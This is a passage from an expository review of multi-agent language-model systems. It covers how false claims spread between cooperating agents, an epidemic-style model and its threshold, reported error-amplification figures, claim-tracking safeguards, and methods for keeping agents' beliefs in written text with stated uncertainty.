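But Lean can't check whether a statement says what its writer meant, or keep agents from wasting time trying to prove a false one, so the agents reviewed one another's statements before starting on proofs. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma because it had reasoned about one case instead of computing it. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof. A separate program confirmed that the statement of the final theorem matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library, so a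 badly worded intermediate statement could waste time but couldn't make the final result wrong.

Prove2Me checks each proof separately, so it would miss a circular argument in which two statements rely on each other. Anthropic therefore recompiled the whole proof, with its 29,511 theorems, and confirmed that it contained no circular arguments.

The second team didn't use Prove2Me. It had 1,000 agents and took 28.7 hours. Each agent worked on its own copy of the files and submitted finished proofs to a shared collection, where a grader checked them. The agents used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Standard database methods work well for claiming tasks because each claim takes an instant and the model does no reasoning while the database processes it. The second team had a head start, with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the first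 team had already proved. Neither run was a controlled experiment, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from the way the agents shared state and how much from better models.

Results from other projects also suggest that the structure of the work matters. In one of Anthropic's programming projects, agents worked easily in parallel while each could take a different failing test, but they got stuck when they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with clear inputs and outputs, but have more trouble as long-lived equals with their own goals.

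Agents that operate a live cluster lack both of the Fermat team's main protections. The records they read can change at any moment, and a checker will reject a canary with the wrong image only if someone has written a rule that it must match geo. Lyu and colleagues wrote such rules by hand for their ten pairs of tasks, but used them only to score the results afterwards.

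## How one false claim spreads through a team

Most teams of agents have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, which rejects a false proof no matter how many agents vouch for it. A false claim can therefore reach other agents as an ordinary message and end up in their own work. *From Spark to Fire*, by Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), models this spread as a kind of infection.

### What counts as adopting a claim

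Xie and colleagues follow one claim at a time, reduced to the smallest statement that can be false on its own, such as "the project needs pandas-v2". They count an agent as adopting the claim if its output implies the claim, or if its conclusion or action depends on it. An agent that writes code that runs only with pandas-v2 has therefore adopted the claim even if it never mentions it, but quoting the claim to reject it doesn't count as adoption.

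Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on the claim in round $t$. The average over all $n$ agents is the coverage:

$$S(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i(t).$$

A team has reached *false consensus* when coverage stays above a chosen level for a chosen number of rounds. In the kettle run, both household robots came to accept that the kettle was in place, so coverage was 100%.

### The spread equation

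The model has two parameters. $\beta$ is the chance that a message from an agent that relies on the claim leads its reader to adopt the claim, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim from one round to the next. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s messages and 0 otherwise.

Agent $j$ relies on the claim with probability $s_j(t)$, so it passes the claim to a given reader with probability $\beta s_j(t)$ and fails to do so with probability $1-\beta s_j(t)$. If the messages act independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of these terms. The chance that at least one succeeds is

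$$f_i(t)=1-\prod_j\big(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\big).$$

In the next round, an agent relies on the claim if it already did and kept it, or if it didn't and has now picked it up:

$$s_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)\,s_i(t)+\big(1-s_i(t)\big)f_i(t).$$

Take four agents that all read one another, with $\beta=0.37$, $\delta=0.025$ and a 5% starting probability for each. A given teammate passes the claim on with probability $0.37\times0.05=0.0185$. All three teammates fail with probability $0.9815^3\approx0.9455$, so $f\approx0.0545$ and

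$$s(1)=0.975\times0.05+0.95\times0.0545\approx0.1005.$$

The probability has doubled to about 10%. Repeating the calculation gives these figures:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted coverage | 5% | 10% | 19% | 35% | 56% | 77% | 90% |

Coverage levels off at about 97%, where the few agents that drop the claim balance the few that pick it up.

For a team this small, however, the equation is exact only for the first round. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of starting with the claim, then in 81% of runs nobody starts with it ($0.95^4\approx0.81$), so nobody can catch it from a teammate. Average coverage therefore cannot exceed 19%. The equation doesn't reflect this limit because it uses averages and doesn't account for teammates tending to have or lack the claim together. It is more useful when at least one agent certainly has the claim,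 as in the experiments.

### When a rare claim grows

While few agents rely on the claim, the equation becomes nearly linear. The factor $1-s_i$ is close to 1, and $f_i$ is close to $\beta\sum_j a_{ij}s_j$. If $A$ is the table of all the $a_{ij}$ and $\mathbf s$ the list of probabilities, then

$$\mathbf s(t+1)\approx\big((1-\delta)I+\beta A\big)\,\mathbf s(t),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the list unchanged.

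How fast the claim grows depends on the *spectral radius* $\rho(A)$, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of $A$. If every agent starts with the number 1 and at each step replaces its number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads, then $\rho(A)$ is the average growth factor per step over many steps. In a fully connected team of four, the numbers go from 1 to 3 to 9, so $\rho(A)=3$. In a star of one manager and four workers, they grow fourfold every two steps, so $\rho(A)=2$. In a one-way chain, the first agent reads nobody, so its number becomes 0 after one step. The next agent's number becomes 0 a step later, and so on until every number is 0, so $\rho(A)=0$.

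In the long run, a rare claim is multiplied by $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$ in each round. It grows if

$$\beta\rho(A)>\delta.$$

For the team of four, the factor is $0.975+0.37\times3\approx2.09$, which matches the doubling in the first round.

### The threshold fails on a simple chain

Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ and $\delta$ by planting a random codeword in teams of five agents and running each team for five rounds, with 20 trials per layout. They counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword.

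| Layout | $\rho(A)$ | Fitted $\beta$ | Fitted $\delta$ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with occasional links back | 0 to 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The predicted curves were typically within three to seven percentage points of the observed ones. Each fit used two adjustable numbers to match four points, which makes this agreement less convincing. The fits also gave all five agents the same starting probability, although the codeword started in one place. In the fitted chain, the first agent doesn't read any other agent's output, so its probability can never rise.

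The threshold is less accurate than the curves. It predicts that a claim in a one-way chain will fade, yet the codeword reached 92% of agents. The spectral radius describes growth over many rounds, which requires a loop that returns the claim to agents that have already passed it on. A five-agent chain has no loop, but a claim can reach the end in only four hand-overs, and agents that have picked it up rarely drop it.

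In layouts with loops, the threshold is too easy to exceed. A single loop makes $\rho(A)$ at least 1, so with $\delta=0.025$ the threshold predicts growth whenever a message has more than a 2.5% chance of passing the claim on. Exceeding it therefore doesn't distinguish teams that spread errors quickly from teams that hardly spread them. Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

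The fitted values are hard to apply to other teams. A codeword is neither true nor false, so agents have no reason to reject it, and a $\delta$ near zero is weak evidence of how well they correct mistakes. $\beta$ also ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 across layouts, though it should be similar in all of them if it measured how readily an agent accepts a message.

### An outdated notice

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues used a claim that mattered to the task. They put a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved in the first agent's instructions, and tested teams of three or four agents built with six popular frameworks. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the sixth, an average of 89% did. Including a reviewer didn't reliably stop the notice from spreading. But a reviewer with no access to the data source has little to check the notice against,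 so the experiment tests teams without fresh observations more than it tests reviewing in general.

In the two star-shaped frameworks, a claim that started with the manager reached an infection rate of 100%. When it started with a worker, the rate was 16% in one framework and 10% in the other. The spread equation can't easily produce this gap. It uses the same $\beta$ for both directions, so with $\delta$ near zero a worker's claim should eventually reach the manager and then everyone else. The managers apparently filtered out much of what the workers wrote, while the workers accepted what the managers wrote.

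Xie and colleagues also argue that errors get harder to correct with time. A correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 "polluted" rounds, one at step 4 after 2.9, and one at step 6 after 3.9. But this measure counts the erroneous material the team produced before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if agents accepted late corrections as easily as early ones.

### What "17.2 times" measures

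Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report much larger differences between layouts in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, teams whose members debated as equals 7.8 times, teams with both a coordinator and direct contact between members 5.1 times, and teams with just a coordinator 4.4 times.

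The independent agents exchange no messages, and the software combines their answers at the end. In the spread equation, all the $a_{ij}$ would be zero, so no agent could pick up a claim from another. The 17.2 therefore can't measure a claim spreading between agents. Kim and colleagues attribute it to individual mistakes that go straight into the combined answer because nobody reviews them.

It isn't a measure of failed tasks either. The task-level factor is

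$$A_e^{\text{task}}=\frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}},$$

where $E$ is the probability of failure. Single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and independent teams 37.0%, which gives $0.630/0.534\approx1.18$. Even a team that failed every task would score only $1/0.534\approx1.87$. An earlier version of the paper nevertheless defined amplification as this ratio and reported 17.2 for it. The current version separates the two and describes the 17.2 as a trace-level factor, estimated by analysing the tokens in the records of the runs. That description doesn't specify what counts as an error or how to follow one through a record, so it is unclear what there were 17.2 times as many of.

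The paper also reports the rate of factual errors. The table shows all three measures relative to a single agent, with the last row calculated from the average success rates.

| Measure | Independent agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-level amplification | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Factual error rate | 1.05 | about 0.77 |
| Task failure | 1.18 | 1.01 |

The 0.77 is an average over all teams whose members review or debate one another's work. By this measure, such teams reduce errors, but by the trace-level factor, they multiply errors more than fourfold. Review seems to help most with lost information. Agents failed to use an established fact, such as an earlier statement about the state, at a rate of 8.3% with a coordinator and 24.1% when working independently.

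Amplification also doesn't explain how well the teams performed. The largest gain over a single agent was 80.8%, on financial analysis, where a team with a coordinator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. The largest loss was 70.0%, in PlanCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft, where a team of independent agents lowered success from 56.8% to 17.0%. Agents can study revenue and costs separately, but each crafting step changes the inventory that the next step depends on. Each team also had to split a single agent's reasoning budget among its members, so each member could reason less.

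Kim and colleagues assigned each layout a single amplification factor for all the benchmarks, so the layout with a factor of 4.4 had a gain of about 81% on financial analysis and a loss of 50% in PlanCraft. Even the independent teams, whose factor was 17.2, did 57% better than a single agent on financial analysis. In the earlier analysis of 180 configurations, amplification appeared to do more harm on tasks with more tools ($p=0.007$). With 260 configurations, the estimate changed sign and was no longer significant ($p=0.332$).

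### Chains in which errors fade

Passing a text along can also remove errors. *Hallucination Cascade*, by Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), describes 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Amplification, the last score divided by the first, was 0.644.

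The score combines similarity to a set of reference facts with a language model's judgement. It isn't the share of false claims, because an answer with 42% false claims couldn't have the 0.789 accuracy that the paper reports before refinement. Factual accuracy fell slightly along the chain, to 0.769, so the later agents may have removed or weakened true statements along with doubtful ones.

In Jamshidi and colleagues' model of a chain, each agent keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous hallucination score and adds a fixed amount $c$ that comes from the question:

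$$h_i=\alpha h_{i-1}+c.$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the score approaches $c/(1-\alpha)$, which has the same form as Boyen and Koller's limit on accumulated errors. A longer chain therefore can't reduce the score to zero as long as the question keeps producing new errors.

This doesn't contradict the results with the outdated notice. A model that has learned about photosynthesis can recognise a false statement about it without looking anything up, but it can't tell from a message whether a company's data source has moved. Agents usually have to check the environment to detect errors about its state, so the fading in these chains is probably a poor guide to how those errors spread.

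A larger team can also spread errors about general knowledge. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tested six agents that answered 1,317 questions over five rounds, rereading their neighbours' answers each time. The questions came from TriviaQA and from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Without any protection, the amplification factor was 1.34. The reproduction number, an epidemiological measure of how many further adoptions one adoption leads to, was 1.08.

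Jamshidi then added checks against outside sources, gave less weight to unreliable agents and isolated some of them. The reproduction number fell to 0.81, and the hallucination rate fell from 11.8% to 7.2%. A reproduction number below 1 should mean that false claims die out, but the amplification factor only fell to 1.08. If this factor compares hallucination at the end of a run with hallucination at the beginning, as in the companion paper, the protected team still finished with slightly more than it started with.

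The six agents may have done worse than the short chains because an agent could receive its own claim back from several neighbours. But the six agents' questions were also chosen partly to elicit mistakes that many models make, and the two papers measure hallucination differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the layout mattered.

### Three agents, one source

How strongly agreement among teammates supports a claim depends on how each of them came to believe it. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an agent asked about it answers correctly 80% of the time. One "yes" makes the claim 80% likely, which is odds of four to one. If three agents say "yes" and their errors are independent, the odds multiply to $4\times4\times4=64$ to one, or 98.5%. If all three rely only on the same document, the second and third answers add no evidence, and the claim is still 80%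 likely.

Most teams are somewhere in between. Suppose that half the time all the agents repeat one source, which is right 80% of the time, and otherwise they make independent errors. Nobody knows which case applies. After three answers of "yes", the probability is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.8^3}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.8^3+0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.2^3}\approx0.86.$$

| Agents, all answering "yes" | 1 | 3 | 10 |
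|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 80% | 98.5% | 99.9999% |
| One shared source half the time | 80% | 86% | 82% |
| Always one shared source | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, unanimous agreement among ten agents is weaker evidence for the claim than unanimous agreement among three. Ten agents with independent errors would all say "yes" to a true claim only 11% of the time, so unanimity among ten suggests that they are repeating one source.

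Agents that run on the same model learned the same facts and misconceptions, so they share a source even if they read different documents. Giving them different roles doesn't change this. Jamshidi and colleagues treat a low spread of hallucination scores among agents as a sign that they may be failing together. Using different models helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that debating teams that mixed stronger and weaker models were on average only 2.0 percentage points more accurate on web research than teams made up of the stronger model, and they attribute most of that gain to the stronger member. Replacing strong models with weaker ones is a hard test of diversity, however, because it also reduces the team's knowledge.

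The spread equation counts two messages that repeat one report as two separate chances to persuade. That may describe how agents behave, but a careful agent should not treat a repeated report as new evidence. In the kettle run, the humanoid's confirmation added no evidence if it was based on Spot's message. A robot that looked in the entryway would have provided a second source.

### Tracking claims between agents

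To judge how well a claim is supported, a team needs to know where it came from. Xie and colleagues built software that keeps such a record and reads every message before delivery:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with those already confirmed. A claim that follows from them passes, and one that contradicts them is blocked. Anything else is uncertain.
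3. In the fast mode, uncertain claims go through with a warning label. The balanced mode checks only those from influential agents, such as a manager, and the strict mode checks them all. The checks use a reference collection and a language model.
4. A message with a blocked claim goes back to its sender, along with the contrary evidence, for rewriting. After a limited number of attempts, the software deletes any claim that still contradicts the record.

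The researchers inserted errors into teams built with three frameworks and counted the runs that produced a usable result without the error. For comparison, they had agents review their own messages before sending them.

| Method | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per successful run | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,700 | 92 s |
| Claim tracking, fast | 88% | 21,200 | 150 s |
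| Claim tracking, balanced | 91% | 30,800 | 180 s |
| Claim tracking, strict | 93% | 57,600 | 218 s |

On average, the fast mode provides most of the strict mode's benefit at well under half the cost. But its results vary by setting, and in one setting with the LangGraph framework, only 58% of runs succeeded.

Blocking false claims mattered more than detecting them. When Xie and colleagues let the software detect false claims but not block them or send them back, only 3.1% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2.2% without any protection. Similarly, agents in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined rarely acted on evidence against an error.

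The remedy is another test of the threshold. In a LangGraph team, the strict mode cut the fitted $\beta$ from 0.42 to 0.04 and final coverage from 80% to 4%. But the fitted $\delta$ also fell, from 0.08 to zero, so $\beta\rho(A)$ was still above it and the threshold still predicted growth. The claim may well have been growing too slowly to matter before the run ended. The software was supposed to raise $\delta$ by prompting corrections, but with so few agents relying on the claim, there was probably too little data to estimate how often they dropped it.

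The researchers inserted the errors in all these tests and built the reference collection themselves. A mistake in ordinary work may concern something the collection doesn't cover. The claim would then remain uncertain, and the software would pass it on with a label.

The blocking rule can also reject a true claim when the environment changes. Suppose the software has confirmed that the cup is in the kitchen, and someone then moves it to the study. An agent that finds the cup in the study correctly reports this, which contradicts the confirmed claim. The record includes the time of each claim, but the blocking rule doesn't use it, so the software would send the correct report back for rewriting and keep the outdated view as the trusted one.

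## Beliefs written in language with their uncertainty

Like the belief list in the 2023 bomb game, several newer methods keep an agent's beliefs in ordinary language. They also control how the agent writes them, and some make it state how sure it is of each one.

### Acting from the belief text alone

*ABBEL* splits each step into two calls to the same language model:

1. The model receives the task's instructions, its previous belief text, its last action and the environment's reply. It writes a new belief text.
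2. The model receives the instructions and the new belief text, and chooses an action.

Anything the model leaves out of the text is gone from the next step onwards.

The researchers tested this in six games. In Wordle and Mastermind, the agent works out a hidden word or code from feedback on its guesses. In Twenty Questions and Guess My City, it narrows down a topic or a place. In Murder Mystery and Customer Service, it looks for a culprit or a fault using free-text replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 each played 40 tasks per game, with the belief text and with the full history.

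Gemini did as well with the belief text as with the full history in most games. It did slightly worse in Mastermind and much better in Murder Mystery, where the agent with the full history tended to keep gathering clues until it ran out of steps. The DeepSeek models usually lost more performance with the belief text, except in Twenty Questions. They had particular trouble in Murder Mystery and Customer Service, where it is harder to tell which details will matter.

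Some failures occurred because the agent didn't update its written beliefs when a customer answered "I'm not sure". It often left them unchanged and so asked the same question again. The customer's ignorance is part of the true state because it determines the reply to a repeated question, so a sufficient summary would have included it.

Other failures came from wrong updates. In one game of Mastermind, the code was 4518. R1 guessed 4517 and received feedback that three digits were in the right place and no others were in the code.

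| | Codes still possible |
|---|---|
| R1's text before the guess | 45, then one of 1, 2, 3 and one of 7, 8, in either order (12 codes) |
| Correct update | 4518, 4527, 4537 |
| R1's text after the guess | 4527, 4537 |

R1 ruled out the true code based on feedback it had never received. With the full history, it could have checked this. If it guesses 4527 next, the reply will show that both remaining codes are wrong. But its text will still list 1 and 8 as excluded, and R1 will no longer have the earlier feedback it needs to rebuild the list.

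### When good predictions hide a bad text

In the *ABBEL* experiments, agents that wrote a belief text and also kept the full history rarely did better than agents with the history alone. R1 sometimes ignored its belief text and worked everything out again from the history. The success of an agent that has both therefore doesn't show whether its belief text is any good.

In *Textual Belief States for World Models*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point. Their models predict the next observation $o$ from the history $h$, a belief text $b$ and an action $a$. A model given both $h$ and $b$ can predict perfectly even if $b$ is always the same meaningless word, because it can get all the information it needs from $h$.

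Their remedy is to force every prediction through the text:

$$h\to b,\qquad (b,a)\to b',\qquad (b',a)\to o.$$

The model writes the belief text $b$ from the history and then loses access to the history. It uses $b$ and the action to write the next belief text $b'$, then predicts the observation from $b'$ and the action. If two histories lead to the same text but require different predictions, the model must get at least one wrong. If its predictions were perfect, the text would therefore have to contain everything in the history that is relevant to the next observation.

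To train a model this way, Gao and colleagues have it write several belief texts for each history, several updates of each text, and several predictions from each update. They score the predictions against the real observation, and each text's reward is the average score of the predictions that follow from it. Smaller rewards discourage repetition and unnecessary facts.

They tested the method on TextWorld, a generator of text adventures, and ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. Both simulators record the true state. The scores below are for Qwen3-32B on the most complex observations. Each score combines the share of the model's facts that are correct with the share of all correct facts that the model includes. A perfect score is 1.

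| | Predictions, history visible | Predictions, history hidden | Belief text, history visible | Belief text, history hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The TextWorld row is the clearest evidence of the problem. The two models predict about equally well, but one has a noticeably worse belief text, a difference that can't be detected from their predictions.

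Hiding the history during training also helped when the models had to predict several steps ahead. After nine steps on TextWorld, the belief text of Qwen3-4B scored 0.21 with the history hidden during training, compared with 0.11 for the model that could see it. Gao and colleagues report this as a 98% improvement, though both scores are low.

The guarantee covers only the next observation. If a key lies two rooms away, the agent can't see it at the next step whatever it does now, so the text could omit the key and still support perfect predictions. Subramanian and colleagues' conditions address this gap by also requiring the summary to predict the next summary. Gao and colleagues point out that accurate updates would extend their guarantee to later steps, but they didn't test whether the better texts help an agent plan. Their texts also list facts without indicating how sure the model is.

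### Grading the belief text

As with summaries, a reward at the end of a run gives little information about any single belief text, so *ABBEL* also graded the texts themselves while training Qwen2.5-7B.

In Combination Lock, a three-character version of Wordle without repeated characters, a program can list the characters still possible in each position. A belief text scored 1 if it implied exactly these lists and 0 otherwise. Grading stopped after the first wrong text in a game, so the model wasn't penalised for building on an earlier mistake.

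| After training | Wrong guesses per game | Most tokens in use at one step |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 9.7 | 2,050 |
| Belief text, rewarded for results only | 10.8 | 1,050 |
| Belief text, also graded | 9.0 | 800 |

Early in training, feedback showed that neither 1 nor 2 was in the lock, but the model then wrote that the first position could be 1 or 2. By the end of training, it drew correct conclusions from several rounds of feedback. With grading, the larger Qwen2.5-14B made 8.3 wrong guesses using the belief text, the same number as with the full history.

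Most tasks have no program that can compute the right belief. For a programming task in which the agent asks a simulated user up to ten questions, the researchers instead graded each written belief by how well the model could reconstruct the user's latest reply from it. The trained agents' code then passed 47.9% of the tests, compared with 45.5% without grading and 51.9% with the full history. This grade rewards keeping the reply even when it doesn't matter to the task, and it doesn't measure whether the reply is true.

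The researchers also tried penalising long belief texts in a task where the agent searches a database to answer a list of questions. With 16 questions, the agent got 3.45 right on average, about as many as the 3.63 it got with the full history, and used a thirteenth of the tokens. One published example shows a risk of such short texts. The question asks whether the building at 200 West Street is taller than another building, but the belief text gives the answer for 110 West 7th Street.

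### Seven degrees of certainty

Words such as "confirmed" mean little unless they are tied to evidence. In one game of Twenty Questions, the answer was "waistcoat". After 15 steps, R1 described a strapless bridal garment in its belief text and marked this as confirmed. Gemini listed 15 numbered facts about a short-sleeved shirt worn with a tuxedo. The errors may have come from the answers the agents received or from how they updated their beliefs, but a waistcoat was unlikely under either description.

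*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives such words fixed meanings. One model, the belief writer, keeps a list of separate claims, each with one of seven labels. "Confirmed" means the agent observed the fact at this step, and "almost certain" means it observed the fact earlier and has seen nothing against it since. "Probable", "possible", "unlikely" and "doubtful" cover weaker evidence, and "unknown" means there is no evidence. A second model, the actor, receives the goal, the list and the latest observation, but not the history.

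Singh and colleagues train the two models together. The actor earns a reward only if it completes the task. The writer's reward is the average of four scores, and drops to zero if the list is badly formatted:

- whether the writer added what was new and removed what the observation contradicted;
- whether the claims and their labels fit the simulator's true state, according to a language model acting as judge;
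- how evenly the writer used the seven labels;
- whether the actor completed the task, with more credit for lists early in the game.

The tests used three kinds of TextWorld game, in which the models had to complete a series of quests, hunt for treasure or cook meals. The models trained only on the quests. The table shows average success.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent with full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |
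| PABU, which keeps a record of progress | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Agent-BRACE with only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Labelled claims, writer not trained with the actor | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Plain summary, writer not trained with the actor | 39.4% | 45.3% |

Agent-BRACE's advantage over the plain summary seems to come more from joint training than from the labels, which Singh and colleagues credit for it. Their comparison removes both at once. Without joint training, labelled claims beat the summary by 11 or 12 points, and joint training adds about 22 more. The finer labels clearly helped the 4B model and helped the 3B model less. In the cooking games, the 4B model did worse with Agent-BRACE (69.0%) than the trained agent with the full history (75.5%).

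Checking the claims against the true state had a mixed effect. Without the two scores that depended on the judge, average success fell from 79.3% to 75.3%, but success at cooking rose to 82.0%.

### Does "almost certain" mean almost certain?

Singh and colleagues compared the labels with how often the claims were true by giving each label a probability, from 1 for "confirmed" to 0 for "unknown", and computing the Brier score. This is the same squared difference as in the cup example, and lower is better. The score fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. That is still worse than the 0.25 that would come from giving every claim a probability of 50%, although they describe it as well below this chance level.

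The improvement also seems to come from seeing more of the house rather than from better labels. "Confirmed" claims were true at least 95% of the time, so their average score is at most 0.05, and their share of all claims rose from 21% to 52%. The overall average fell from 0.40 to 0.28, so the other claims must have averaged about 0.5 both at the start and at the end.

Some of this comes from the scale. Claims labelled "unknown" were true 68% of the time early in a game and 54% later on. If "unknown" means that there is no evidence either way, a rate near one half is reasonable and shouldn't be compared with zero. The training may also have made the labels worse. The reward for variety is highest when the writer uses all seven labels equally often, even if the agent has just seen most of the facts. The judge that measured accuracy also supplied rewards during training, so the writer may have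 learned to score well with that judge in particular.

The top two labels are still useful, since "almost certain" claims were true at least 91% of the time. But this depends on the environment, and in these games nobody moves things without the agent seeing it. In the house where someone moves the cup with a 10% chance per step, the rules would keep "the cup is in the kitchen" at "almost certain" after ten steps, when the correct probability is 55%.

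### Keeping the conclusion that lost

Liao and colleagues designed Belief Memory for notes that an agent keeps between sessions. An ordinary memory would store only "API X failed", but Belief Memory also stores rival explanations, such as a temporary limit on requests. Each conclusion has its own score, and the agent sees up to four rival conclusions when it looks something up.

A new conclusion starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. When a language model finds further support of strength $\Delta$, the score $p$ becomes

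$$p'=\min\{1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\}.$$

Suppose the score for "API X is down" starts at 0.7, and every further timeout has a strength of 0.7. Two more timeouts raise the score to 0.91 and then to 0.97. This update has the same form as Xie and colleagues' formula for messages from several teammates, and it also assumes that each piece of evidence is independent. But three timeouts in one minute probably have a single cause. They are also about as likely if the service is limiting requests as if it is down, so they should hardly favour either explanation.

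If an observation supports a rival conclusion, the old conclusion's score drops to 0.25, whether it was 0.70 or 0.97. After one successful call, "API X works" would therefore rank first, but one more timeout would cut its score to 0.25 and raise "API X is down" to about 0.78. Liao and colleagues criticise ordinary memory for letting one passing error reverse a stored conclusion. Under their rules, one error can still reverse the ranking, although the agent continues to see the lower-ranked conclusion.

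Liao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the scores "are not calibrated probabilities", but they tested how well the scores rank conclusions. Across 211 questions about long conversations, the true conclusion ended up with the highest score 87.7% of the time. In another test, they planted 102 wrong conclusions and then supplied a mixture of helpful and misleading observations. Belief Memory corrected nearly twice as many of the wrong conclusions as a memory that stored only one conclusion per topic did.

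On ALFWorld, agents using Belief Memory completed 59.9% of tasks when it drew on 1,500 recorded runs and 58.7% with 3,000, but only 52.5% with 1,000 and 53.3% with 2,000. ReadAgent, the best ordinary memory, reached 54.0%, so Belief Memory doesn't reliably beat it. Agents with no memory completed 22.4%. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, Belief Memory scored 42.4 with GPT-4o-mini. Mem0, a popular system, scored 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it and 41.0 according to its developers.

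Keeping competing conclusions in memory seems to matter more than keeping their scores. Success on ALFWorld fell from 59.9% to 51.8% when agents saw all the conclusions without their scores, and to 28.7% when the memory kept only the top conclusion. The 28.7% figure probably exaggerates the benefit of keeping competing conclusions, because several ordinary memories that also store single conclusions did much better.

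The ALFWorld agents used a memory built in advance from other runs, so this tests lessons learned rather than tracking of a changing house. As an entry ages, searches become less likely to return it, but its score stays the same.

### The cup and the plate on one tray

All these lists have trouble with claims that depend on each other. Suppose an agent leaves a cup and a plate on a tray in the kitchen. There is a 10% chance that someone has since carried the tray to the study, and the cup and the plate never leave the tray. A camera then unexpectedly shows the cup in the study, with the rest of the tray out of view. Agent-BRACE's rules tell the writer to replace any claim that an observation contradicts, which could give this result:

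| Claim | Belief text before | Belief text after | Correct probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup is in the kitchen | almost certain | removed | 0% |
| The cup is in the study | unlikely | confirmed | 100% |
| The plate is in the kitchen | almost certain | almost certain | 0% |

The picture doesn't show the plate, so it doesn't contradict the text about the plate. The agent now goes to the wrong room for it.

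The separate claims were misleading even before the picture arrived. Each object had a 90% chance of being in the kitchen. An agent that treats the claims as independent would conclude that there is an 81% chance that both objects are there and an 18% chance that they are in different rooms. The correct probabilities are 90% and zero.

A writer could easily express the connection in language by adding "the cup and the plate are on the same tray". But a label applies to only one claim, so the model then has to use the added sentence at every update.

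*ABBEL*'s grades for Combination Lock have the same weakness. Suppose the agent's first guess is 0, 1, 2, and it learns that 0 is in the lock but not in the first position, and that 1 and 2 are not in the lock. This feedback leaves 84 possible codes, but the lists of possible digits for each position allow 294 because they don't show that 0 must be in one of the last two positions. A belief text could omit that fact and still get full marks. R1's text in Mastermind avoided this problem by describing whole codes, which is practical only while few possibilities remain.

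This kind of *belief-state* arithmetic is easy for a computer. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) uses hand-written code to do it and to describe the resulting belief to the model in words.

### Working out what a partner knows

In a team, an agent also needs beliefs about what its teammates believe. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes CoBel-World, a system that has agents write these beliefs in a fixed notation. If Alice sees Bob with a banana, she records that Bob is holding a banana. If Bob tells her that he found an apple in the bedroom, she records that *Bob believes* the apple is in the bedroom.

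The agents first agree on a set of rules about the task and about what each of them can do. From then on, each agent repeats the same procedure:

1. It updates its beliefs about the house from what it sees and hears, and its beliefs about its partner from the partner's messages.
2. It predicts how both will change, and plans its own next action.
3. It works out what its partner is likely to do.
4. It looks for conflicts, such as two agents about to search the same room, and for facts that only one of them knows.
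5. If it finds a problem, it sends a message about it. Otherwise it carries on working.

Wang and colleagues compared this with CoELA, whose agents draft a message at every decision, and CaPo, whose agents hold a discussion after certain events. In TDW-MAT, two agents carry objects to a destination, and in C-WAH they do household chores. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| | CoELA | CaPo | CoBel-World |
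|---|---|---|---|
| TDW-MAT, share of subtasks completed | 80.7% | 79.4% | 85.1% |
| TDW-MAT, tokens in messages | 2,512 | 4,433 | 901 |
| C-WAH, steps needed with symbolic observations | 60.5 | 59.9 | 52.3 |
| C-WAH, steps needed with visual observations | 99.0 | 98.7 | 71.3 |

Across three models, CoBel-World agents used 64% to 79% fewer tokens in messages than whichever of the two rivals used fewer. These figures exclude the tokens the agents used to reason about their partners, so total token use may not have fallen.

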